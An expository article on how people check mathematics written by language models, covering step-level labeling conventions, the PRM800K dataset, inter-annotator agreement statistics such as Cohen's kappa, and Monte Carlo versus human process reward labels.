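# Human judgment of mathematical steps and proofs written by language models

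## What people are asked to decide when they check a model's mathematics

People now use language models to produce a great deal of mathematics, from homework answers to proofs of statements that had gone unproved for decades. Software does part of the work of checking whether this mathematics is right, and people do the rest. Contractors go through solutions line by line, former competition contestants score proofs, and research mathematicians read proofs in their own specialty much as they would for a journal.

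The amount of mathematics to check has grown quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of them had a complete machine-checkable certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech et al. consider this rate normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the certificates matched the original problems.

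### Four things to check

A small invented problem shows what there is to check. Find every positive whole number n for which n² − 1 is prime. Suppose a model writes this:

1. For n = 1 the value is 0, which is not prime; for n = 2 it is 3, which is prime.
2. For every n above 2, n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 and larger than 3.
3. A multiple of 3 that is larger than 3 is not prime.
4. So n = 2 is the only solution.

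The answer is right, and step 2 is false. It is easy to see how someone might believe it, since n = 4, 5, 7 and 8 give 15, 24, 48 and 63. But n = 6 gives 35. That number isn't prime either, because it equals 5 × 7, which has nothing to do with 3. (A sound argument writes n² − 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1) and observes that both factors exceed 1 once n exceeds 2.)

A check of the final answer compares "2" with an answer key. A program can do it in an instant, and this solution passes.

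In a check of the steps, the judge gives each unit of the solution, usually a line or a sentence, a step label that marks it correct or incorrect. Here step 1 is correct and step 2 is the first error, the earliest step that the judge finds wrong.

A judge checking the whole written proof decides whether the argument establishes the claim. This one doesn't, because it doesn't rule out n = 6 or any other multiple of 3. The judge must also weigh what the writer left out. Step 3 is stated without a reason, which most readers will accept. But if the model had replaced steps 2 and 3 with only the sentence "for n above 2, n² − 1 is never prime", every line would be true and the proof would still fail, because the missing justification (a gap) is what the proof had to supply.

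The fourth check needs a formal proof, written in a computer language such as Lean so that a program can test every inference. The program would reject step 2. People still have to judge statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the original. If the formal version read only "if n² − 1 is prime, then n = 2", a proof could pass without showing that n² − 1 is prime when n = 2.

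In practice, models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. One grade-school problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". When annotators read a sample of its solutions with right answers, they found at least one wrong step in about 20% of them.

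That model is old and weak by present standards, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models that were at the frontier when the study began. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. That figure depends on judgment calls, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels personally.

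### Who does the checking

Labelers judge a solution one step at a time, deciding whether each step is correct and reasonable given the problem and the steps before it. In the best-known project of this kind, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labelers marked each step of model-written solutions to competition-style school problems as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases. The team published the roughly 800,000 labels as PRM800K.

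Graders score whole proofs of competition problems. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five people with experience at the level of the Putnam (a North American undergraduate contest) or a national olympiad grade 435 model-written proofs of 145 problems. They scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that listed what earns and loses points on that problem. Unlike a labeler, a grader has to decide how much of a full solution an attempt is worth. Graders also have known solutions to help them, which are rarely available in research.

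In First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, referees judge AI-written solutions to research-level problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists and sent each solution to at least two of them, under a random animal name that concealed which system had produced it. Each solution received one of four ratings: essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Each problem's author had supplied a human proof, but referees couldn't judge a solution just by comparing it with that proof. One system solved a problem on stochastic differential equations by a different route from the human proof, and the referees had to check that route separately. In the third round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness,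 exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to receive a single combined rating.

### Why the labels matter

Developers train a model partly by rewarding good output, and people's labels can help determine what gets rewarded. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Under outcome supervision, the flawed solution above would earn full reward, and training would make reasoning like step 2 a little more likely. A long solution with a single slip near the end would be marked wrong, with no credit for the sound steps before it and no indication of where the slip is. Lightman and colleagues hired people to label steps because a program can check the final answers to their problems, but there is no simple way to automate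 feedback on steps. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a new solution is correct. Mistakes in the labels can therefore affect how the reward model judges solutions that no person reads.

How much process supervision helps depends on the goal. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained on final answers alone with one trained to imitate complete human-written solutions. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), but among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the answer-trained model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the other's. Lightman and colleagues, working with harder problems and far more labels, found that a reward model trained on steps was also better at picking out solutions with correct final answers. Their main comparison is weakened by using different training data for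 the two methods, but a smaller experiment on matched data, with a large model supplying the labels instead of humans, also favored training on steps. However, the reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers agreed more with human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). In school arithmetic, at least, recognizing a sound step seems to be easier for a model than working out the answer in advance.

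Human verdicts also support public claims about what AI can do. First Proof (2026) announced that the best system in its third round had solved nine of ten research problems, a count that depends on the decisions thirty reviewers made over two days. Replacing the people with a model grader, a language model that scores proofs, can change the result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave a system built on the Nemotron models 30 out of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with full credit (seven points) on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Two separate model-based evaluations had credited the proofs for those two problems, so the reported score would have been higher without the official grades.

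### Measuring whether judges agree

Most steps and proofs have no answer key, so researchers commonly have two judges rate the same item and compare their answers. Exact agreement is the share of items to which both give the same label or score. It depends heavily on how specific the question is. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step held the first error. Counting neighboring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64%. The sample is small, but the drop is too large for that alone to explain.

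Exact agreement has another weakness, which is that two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often the judges' labels would match if each judge used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels independently of the other judges.

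Suppose two judges each label the same 100 steps, nearly all of which look correct to both:

| | Judge B: correct | Judge B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: correct | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Judge A: wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Two judges agree on 90 of 100 steps, 89 that both call correct and 1 that both call wrong, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each judge says "correct" on 94% of the steps, so by chance both would say "correct" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of them and both would say "wrong" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, which makes chance agreement 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. If the judges had agreed on 45 correct steps and 45 wrong ones and split the other ten evenly, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80.

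Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it arises when one outcome is very common or when a judge strongly favors one label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners agreed on 88% of 60 dogs' eyes, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

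The low kappa in the table above is the fault of the judges, not the statistic. Their job was to find bad steps, and they agreed on only one of the eleven steps that at least one of them marked wrong. But a pair of judges with a kappa of 0.11 on mostly correct steps isn't necessarily worse than a pair with 0.80 on an even mixture of correct and wrong steps, so comparing kappas across datasets is risky. Kowalska and colleagues advise also reporting agreement on each label separately, calculated as twice the number of steps to which both judges gave that label, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. For the table, this gives 95% on "correct" and 17% on "wrong", which is more informative than either the overall agreement of 90% or the kappa of 0.11.

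Uesato and colleagues report 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.915 when two annotators had to name the first wrong step in solutions to problems the model found difficult. On right-answer solutions, where annotators only had to say whether the whole solution was correct, agreement was 87% but kappa was 0.34. The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, while a fault behind a right answer can be subtle. Part of the difference arises because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Working backward from the formula, chance agreement was about 80% on the yes-or-no question and near 6% on naming a step, where there are many steps to choose from. The team had also dropped annotators with low agreement before computing the 0.915, which raises it slightly. The disagreement affects the error rate reported for the answer-trained model, which is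 19.8% averaged over annotators, 7.9% if both must find a fault, and 31.7% if one is enough.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges can disagree even when neither has misread the mathematics. The largest source of disagreement in the physics pilot was how to label passages where a model tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it. Two careful physicists could label the same passage differently until the team made a rule that abandoning an approach is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. Researchers resolve such disagreements through adjudication, either by discussion or by asking another judge.

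Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, which is harder to notice. Two hurried judges who test step 2 of the invented solution only on n = 4 and n = 5 will both call it correct. A faulty answer key can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. People marking against that key would have agreed with one another while rejecting correct answers.

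Researchers measure error directly by mixing in items with a gold label, which they have fixed in advance or reached by consensus, and counting how often a labeler matches it. For their screening test, Uesato and colleagues used only solutions on which three of the authors had agreed about the first major mistake. Requiring agreement makes gold labels more trustworthy, but it also biases them toward clear cases, so a labeler who passes may still do badly on subtle mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer.

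## What it means for a single step to be correct

Before researchers can set a gold label for a step, they must decide what "correct" means for one line of a longer argument. Projects have defined it differently, so pooling their labels mixes several meanings of the word.

### Positive, neutral and negative

Several later datasets and tools build on PRM800K, whose labels Lightman and colleagues defined in two ways. In the main text of their paper, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a technically valid but poor suggestion. The definitions in the appendix are stricter. There, a neutral step must be appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and must contain only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the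 solution, and all other steps are negative.

The two versions agree on obvious blunders and on clear, useful deductions, but they differ on common cases in between. A line that only restates the problem is positive under the main text, because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral under the appendix. A true line that takes ten minutes to confirm is positive under the main text and negative under the appendix. A poor but valid suggestion is neutral under the main text, but negative under the appendix if the labeler finds it unreasonable.

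Labelers worked from separate written instructions, which are closer to the appendix, and rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. For a step to be Great, the labeler had to be able to verify it in about 30 seconds. A quick search for a trigonometric identity was fine, but labelers were supposed to mark a step Bad if checking it took pencil and paper, even if it was true. Steps that wandered off topic, went in circles or ran into an obvious dead end were also Bad. But a sensible idea that eventually failed could be Great, because the team wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. The steps with negative labels in PRM800K can therefore include true ones, and those with positive labels can include steps from approaches that failed.

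The neutral label let the team postpone deciding whether to count neutral steps as correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the reward model's probabilities that each step was correct, and they got the best results when they counted neutral as correct. This choice can change a score greatly. For example, if neutral counts as correct and each of a solution's 16 steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the product is about 0.72. If the model rates two of those steps, both harmless restatements, 90% likely to be neutral, and neutral counts as negative, each of the two can contribute at most 0.1 and the score falls below 0.01.

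### A solution with thirteen unlabeled steps

One problem in PRM800K is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000, but the model's 16-step solution ends with 320,000.

Step 1 restates the problem and step 2 proposes factoring both numbers into primes. The labeler rated both 0 (neutral) because they are fine but make no progress. In step 3 the model wrote that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴. The labeler rated this −1, since the product is 320,000 and the correct factorization of 200,000 is 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeler also rated four alternative versions of step 3, giving −1 to the one that repeated the mistake and 0 to the other three. Tasks in the main phase of the project always ended once a labeler found an error, so the other 13 steps have no label.

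In steps 4 to 13 the model works out the prime factorization of 20!. All ten steps are true and none of them uses step 3. Step 14 is the general rule for finding a greatest common factor from two factorizations, which is also true. In step 15 the model compares the factorizations and takes the lowest powers of 2 and 5 to be 9 and 4, and in step 16 it multiplies 2⁹ by 5⁴ to get 320,000. Both steps follow from the earlier lines, but the result is impossible because no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000.

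### Valid steps that rest on a false one

Whether step 16 is correct depends on how correctness is defined. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a step is incorrect only if there is an error in deriving it from the problem and the earlier steps. By that definition, step 16 is correct, and step 3 is the only wrong step in the solution.

A labeler can also require that both a step and everything it depends on be correct. For *Hard2Verify*, a set of labeled proofs and solutions to recent olympiad problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told annotators to reject any step derived from a wrong one, even if its own logic and arithmetic are right. In their toy example, a solution starts with 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as wrong. Steps 15 and 16 would fail this test, while steps 4 to 14 would pass because they don't depend on step 3. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps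 (42%) as incorrect, including steps that were wrong only because they were derived from a wrong step.

Judging a step only by whether its statement is true gives yet another verdict. Suppose the model had written 200,000 = 2⁶ · 5⁴ in step 3, which is also false. The lowest powers would then be 6 and 4, and step 16 would give 40,000, the right answer. Pandit and colleagues' annotators would have to mark step 16 wrong even though its statement would be true.

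Lightman and colleagues left steps after the first mistake unlabeled, and *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) treats the correctness of logical steps after an incorrect one as undefined. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only for the first major mistake, then labeled that step and everything after it incorrect. Their label shows whether all the steps so far are correct. Someone who reads it as a judgment of the individual step will conclude that valid later steps are wrong.

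| Rule for steps after an error | Step 3 | Steps 4–14 | Steps 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step's own derivation (*Right Is Not Enough*) | wrong | correct | correct |
| Also reject steps built on an error (Pandit and colleagues) | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Reject everything from the first error on (Uesato and colleagues) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stop at the first error (Lightman and colleagues) | wrong | no label | no label |

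The same solution has one, three or fourteen wrong steps, depending on the rule. Sometimes nobody chooses the rule deliberately, because the annotation tool sets it by default. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks all later steps incorrect. Potato's developers cite PRM800K as the basis for the tool, but this default is Uesato and colleagues' rule. A project that wants independent labels has to switch to the other mode, in which annotators rate each step separately.

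A step that follows validly from true steps is also true. The earliest false step in a solution must therefore be invalidly derived, so a labeler who checks only derivations will find an error there, or earlier if the model reached something true by a bad argument. Later steps can be false even when they are valid, which is a good reason to treat the first error as special. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each solution with the position of its first error because the meaning of correctness may become ambiguous after it.

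Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for ending the labels at the first error. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and with these labels, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution. They also wanted to limit the labelers' work. Without an answer key, labelers judging whether a solution is right must already find its first mistake or establish that there is none, so labeling the steps up to that point takes little extra effort. Stopping there loses the information that labels on the later steps would provide.

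Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, keep that information with a separate label. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. For step 15, these are steps 3, 13 and 14. A step with a fault of its own is a native error, and a valid step with at least one incorrect premise is an accumulation error. Step 3 is therefore a native error, steps 15 and 16 are accumulation errors, and the rest are correct. This scheme seems the most informative because its labels determine the verdicts in the table's first three rows, but a labeler has to trace what each step depends on.

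Models have difficulty making this distinction. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified only 13% of accumulation errors when it saw the whole preceding solution. It identified 45% when it first picked out each step's premises and judged the step against those alone. The reference labels came from another model. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels, too few to explain the gap.

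One compromise is to accept steps that mention an earlier error without relying on it. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which concerns reasoning about sound recordings, annotators accept a step that only restates the current position, even after a mistake, but reject one that uses the mistake to support a conclusion or rule out an answer. This distinction is sensible, but annotators must still decide when a restatement starts to support a conclusion.

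### Errors that belong to no step

Some solutions fail because they leave something out. The instructions for PRM800K include the equation x² + x = 0. A solution rewrites it as x(x + 1) = 0, observes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true, but the solution never returns to the case x = 0, so the labeler is supposed to mark the answer itself Bad.

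Pandit and colleagues adopted the same convention for proofs. If a proof misses a case, there is no text to mark, so annotators mark the concluding step as incorrect. If the missing case concerns an intermediate result, they mark the step that states that result and everything that depends on it. The first marked error is therefore the first step that the omission makes incorrect. The missing case may belong many lines earlier, and a model trained on the label gets no direct indication of where.

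### Redundant steps

A step can be true and useless. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, score these two properties separately. Their evaluator, ReasonEval, assigns each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative, and they define:

validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

If the evaluator gave the first step of the 20! solution probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the step's validity would be 0.95 and its redundancy 0.70. Xia and colleagues score a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step. One wrong step is therefore enough to give a solution low validity, which is reasonable, but one unnecessary step, such as an opening restatement of the problem, is enough to give it high redundancy, which seems harsh.

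Redundant steps were much harder to detect than invalid ones. Xia and colleagues' best evaluators reached an AUC of 93% for invalid steps but only 72% for redundant ones. AUC is the chance that an evaluator ranks a randomly chosen bad step as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing. They attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy, but the labels may also contribute. The redundant examples came from PRM800K, and Xia and colleagues read its neutral label as "correct but no progress". If some labelers also used neutral for doubtful steps, as the main text of Lightman and colleagues' paper suggests, some of the examples aren't redundant.

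In the PRM800K instructions, the boundary between Great and Okay steps is imprecise. For a problem about the last digit of 2^10,000, listing 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on is Great at first, because a pattern will emerge. Eventually the model is stalling, and the steps become Okay. According to the instructions, the change could reasonably come anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two careful labelers can differ on several steps in a row.

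Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, found a smaller difference for people. On the benchmark's 100-point score, humans got 80 for redundancy and an average of 84 for the soundness categories. But GPT-4o had inserted the flaws into correct solutions, and an inserted detour may be easier to notice than one that arose naturally. Song and colleagues also class circular logic as a form of redundancy. That is reasonable when a model returns to an earlier line and wastes time. A proof that assumes its own conclusion has a more serious flaw, and labelers should not treat it as merely long-winded.

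### Steps that go wrong and are later put right

Newer models often notice their own mistakes. Suppose that after step 3 the model had added, "Wait, that product is 320,000. The factorization is 2⁶ · 5⁵," and had then reached 40,000. Under the stop-at-first-error convention, the labeler never gets to the correction. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, the labeler marks both the correction and the right answer incorrect. A reward model trained on many such labels could learn to penalize self-correction, which its developers want.

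*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect (error propagation), and a step that fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors is correct (error cessation). Under these rules, step 3 in the example stays wrong, but everything after the correction can be right. *OPV* (2025) goes further by instructing a model grader to count a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it, so the whole solution would be free of errors. Yeadon and colleagues' physics annotators would have counted step 3 as an error even though the model withdrew it, because their rule excused abandoned approaches but not false claims.

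Yang and colleagues also tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had wrong steps that the language model later corrected. The best reward model recognized 98% of the first set as correct and 88% of the second, while the weakest recognized 79% and 27%. Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, so under their definition a solution with a corrected mistake should score low. The reward models may have been scoring solutions as they were trained to, although people now want the scores to measure something else.

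Labeling steps beyond the first error clearly provides more labels per solution, but it has improved accuracy only modestly so far. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions, with and without the later steps, and used them to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. On MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems, accuracy was 79.2% with the later steps and 78.0% without. The first-error method also reached 79.2% when they gave it extra solutions to equalize the number of labels. On a 2024 contest, accuracy was 23% with the later steps and 17% without, a difference of two problems out of 30.

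### Where one step ends

All of this assumes that the text is divided into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, and a step in PRM800K is often a single sentence. Pandit and colleagues asked models to mark the steps themselves, and discarded solutions that had only a few long, dense steps. Long reasoning is often split at every blank line, but Yang and colleagues say this breaks up connected thoughts and multiplies the annotators' work, so they had a language model regroup the text by meaning. On the 2024 contest problems, the regrouped solutions averaged 26 steps and about 12,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is an average of about 500 tokens per step, or several paragraphs of text.

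How a solution is divided into steps affects its labels. Step 3 of the 20! solution contains two equalities. The first, 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴, is false, and the second, 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴, is true. Together they get one negative label. If they were separate steps, the first would get a negative label, and the second would get a positive one under a rule that judges each derivation on its own. If the whole factorization of 20! were a single step, the solution would have 7 steps, and Pandit and colleagues' rule would reject 3 of 7 instead of 3 of 16. Error rates per step are therefore not comparable between datasets that divide solutions differently, even when labelers follow the same instructions.

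### Correct steps and promising steps

Human step labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to produce them automatically for problems with known answers. A program takes a solution up to some step and has a model write N different continuations from that point. It counts the number K that reach the right answer. Researchers call this Monte Carlo labeling, after the general practice of estimating a probability by random sampling, and turn the count into a label in one of two ways:

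soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

Both labels estimate the chance that this particular model will get from this step to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The altered 20! solution shows how much the two can differ. Starting from the false line 200,000 = 2⁶ · 5⁴, any competent model will factor 20!, take the lowest powers, 6 and 4, and get the right answer, 40,000. If all eight continuations do this, both labels are 1. Starting from the line the model actually wrote, 200,000 = 2⁹ · 5⁴, a model that relies on it gets 320,000 every time, and both labels are 0. Both factorizations are false, and a person would mark both wrong.

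A correct step can also be labeled wrong because the model is too weak to finish from there. If the model has a one in ten chance of success from a given step and the program draws eight continuations, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The hard label is then 0 in 43% of cases and 1 otherwise, whether the step is true or false. The soft label is noisy too. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that another round of sampling could give a different K, and proposes training on the count itself, so that three successes out of eight carry less weight than thirty out of eighty.

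Recent criticism has focused on how the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. *SCAN* (2025) argues that a reward model trained on these labels learns the potential of that model, which makes mistakes of its own. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that a step's correctness depends on the reasoning and should not change with the model that continues it. The labels do change in practice. Yang and colleagues found that two models produced the same hard label for only 79% of steps. Xie and colleagues propose using a language model to detect continuations that succeed by explicitly correcting the step, and counting those as failures. That removes one source of false credit, but it would not catch 200,000 = 2⁶ · 5⁴, because the continuations don't need to correct that line and never do.

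Solutions with right answers are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is hard. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the share that did rose from 3.5% on the easiest of its four problem sets to 51.8% on the hardest. Xia and colleagues' test for invalid steps used only solutions with right answers, where the two notions of correctness differ most. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels reached an AUC of 77% at spotting the wrong steps. ReasonEval, built on the same base model but trained on PRM800K's human labels, reached 86% with about a sixth as many labeled solutions.

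Monte Carlo labels can still be useful. Someone who wants a model to reach more right answers may care more about promising steps than about correct ones, and training with *Math-Shepherd*'s labels raised one small model's score on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a related measure that adds a term for how much the latest step improved the chance of success. A restatement of the problem would barely change that chance, so it would get almost nothing from the extra term, much as it gets a 0 in PRM800K.

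The confusion comes from calling both kinds of model "process reward models". Pandit and colleagues write that these models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. That is true of models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but not of Lightman and colleagues' model, which learned from people's judgments of the steps. The choice between these labels largely disappears for proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and a program cannot count successes until a person or another system has judged the proofs.

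## How step labels are collected from people

A team collecting step labels from people has to choose whom to hire, which solutions to show them, how much help to give them and what to do when they disagree. Each choice affects the labels, even when the definition of a correct step stays the same. PRM800K is the natural starting point because it is far larger than the other human-labeled sets, and because Lightman and colleagues published the raw records and described how they collected them.

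### The two phases of PRM800K

The raw *PRM800K* dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the team removed the labels on questions meant to test the labelers and those from tasks that a labeler couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. According to the dataset's documentation, a labeler could abandon a task because the problem was broken, because it was taking too long or because the instructions were unclear. The filter therefore probably removed some of the solutions that were hardest to judge.

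The problems came from MATH, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The paper's acknowledgements include Scale, a data-labeling company that presumably supplied the labelers. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) described recruiting doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistantship at slightly higher pay. Lightman expected people able to supervise olympiad problems to be harder to find and more expensive.

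In phase 1, labelers built solutions together with the model. At each step they rated several candidates for the next step, and could write their own if all were negative. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive one. The process was slow, the candidates were repetitive, and many solutions got stuck in a long run of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

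In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers read each one until they found an error. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the latest process reward model ranked them. The team sent labelers the highest-ranked solutions that had wrong final answers, then retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

Labeling was quicker than in later projects. The labeler who judged the solution about 20! and 200,000 spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on its seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each. One task isn't enough to establish an average, but this pace fits the 30-second guideline in the instructions.

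Stopping at the first error saved time but made the data harder to reuse. *ProcessBench* counted only 90 complete labeled solutions in PRM800K's test data, all from phase 1.

### Testing the labelers

Before joining phase 2, every labeler had to judge the same 30 solutions. The researchers had marked in advance which steps a person could reasonably call incorrect, and admitted those who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time. Accepting more than one step as the answer is sensible, since careful readers can differ about where an argument first goes wrong.

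The test was short enough for luck to affect who passed. A labeler could miss 7 of the 30 questions and still pass. A labeler who would agree with the researchers on 65% of such questions in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing, and one who would agree on 85% has about a 7% chance of failing.

The team kept testing labelers after admitting them. In each round it mixed another 10 to 20 solutions into the ordinary tasks as test questions. It removed labelers whose results slipped too far and used the common mistakes to prepare teaching material for the rest. Over ten rounds this comes to 100 to 200 hidden questions, a much better basis for judging a labeler than the first 30.

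The 75% threshold is a poor guide to how many of PRM800K's labels are wrong. It was a minimum, and many labelers may have done much better. It also applied to whole solutions, while the dataset's labels apply to single steps. If a labeler blames step 5 for an error in step 6, the whole solution counts as a miss, even though the labels on the first four steps are right. But each record holds only one labeler's ratings, so a careless mark on an ordinary task could enter the training data unchecked. Audits of the finished labels, covered in the next section, are a better guide.

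### Why labelers saw mostly wrong solutions

Labeling is expensive, and labels on obviously bad solutions do little to improve a reward model that already rates those solutions low. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for solutions they called "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current reward model rated highly although the final answer was wrong. Such a solution must contain at least one wrong step that the reward model misjudged, and a label that identifies this step corrects that error. Because the answer key already shows that the solution contains an error, the labeler only has to find where it is.

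Not every solution fit this description. The reward model had given the 20! solution a score of about 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly wrong. The team sometimes took the few highest-scoring wrong solutions for each problem, and on some problems even the best of these may have scored low.

The strategy lowered the share of solutions that ended in the correct answer from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. The researchers had deliberately added some of these correct phase 2 solutions, and others were included because the automatic answer check had made a mistake. Still, 74.1% of the labeled steps in phase 2 were correct, since a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first error.

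Labelers also saw the true final answer to each problem, but not a worked solution. Lightman and colleagues supplied the answer because it can help labelers notice their own misunderstandings, and they left out the worked solution so that labelers wouldn't favor one route to the answer. A labeler who compared the true answer with the model's therefore knew in about 87% of phase 2 tasks that the solution contained an error. A labeler who never compared them would still learn after a few dozen tasks that most solutions were wrong.

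Knowing that a solution's final answer was wrong probably affected the labels in two ways. It helped people find real errors, because anyone who reached the end without finding one knew to look again. It also gave them a reason to blame something, so they may sometimes have marked a clumsy but valid step as wrong when the mistake came later. When the final answer is right, a labeler may read less suspiciously, although the reasoning can still be bad. PRM800K contains relatively few solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning, even though catching them is one of the main reasons to collect step labels.

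Lightman and colleagues didn't measure these effects, because repeating the collection under other conditions would have cost too much. They tested the selection strategy in a smaller experiment in which their large reward model replaced the labelers. Choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random, which is good evidence that these solutions are more informative. The experiment didn't test human suspicion, because the reward model scored the steps without being told that an error was likely. When the researchers also retrained the model that selected solutions between rounds, as they had done in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better.

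Other teams also concentrated their labeling on cases where models had failed. Uesato and colleagues collected training labels only for problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset, in which 85% of the sampled solutions had wrong answers, partly to avoid paying for too many labels on correct steps. The *ProcessBench* team wanted a test rather than training data, so it chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. This is a better design for a test because it can reveal a judge who finds errors everywhere as well as one who finds none.

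### What the labels achieved

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the one with the highest score. A better reward model picks a correct solution more often. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues got these results:

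| Way of choosing the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Most common answer, with no reward model | 69.6% |

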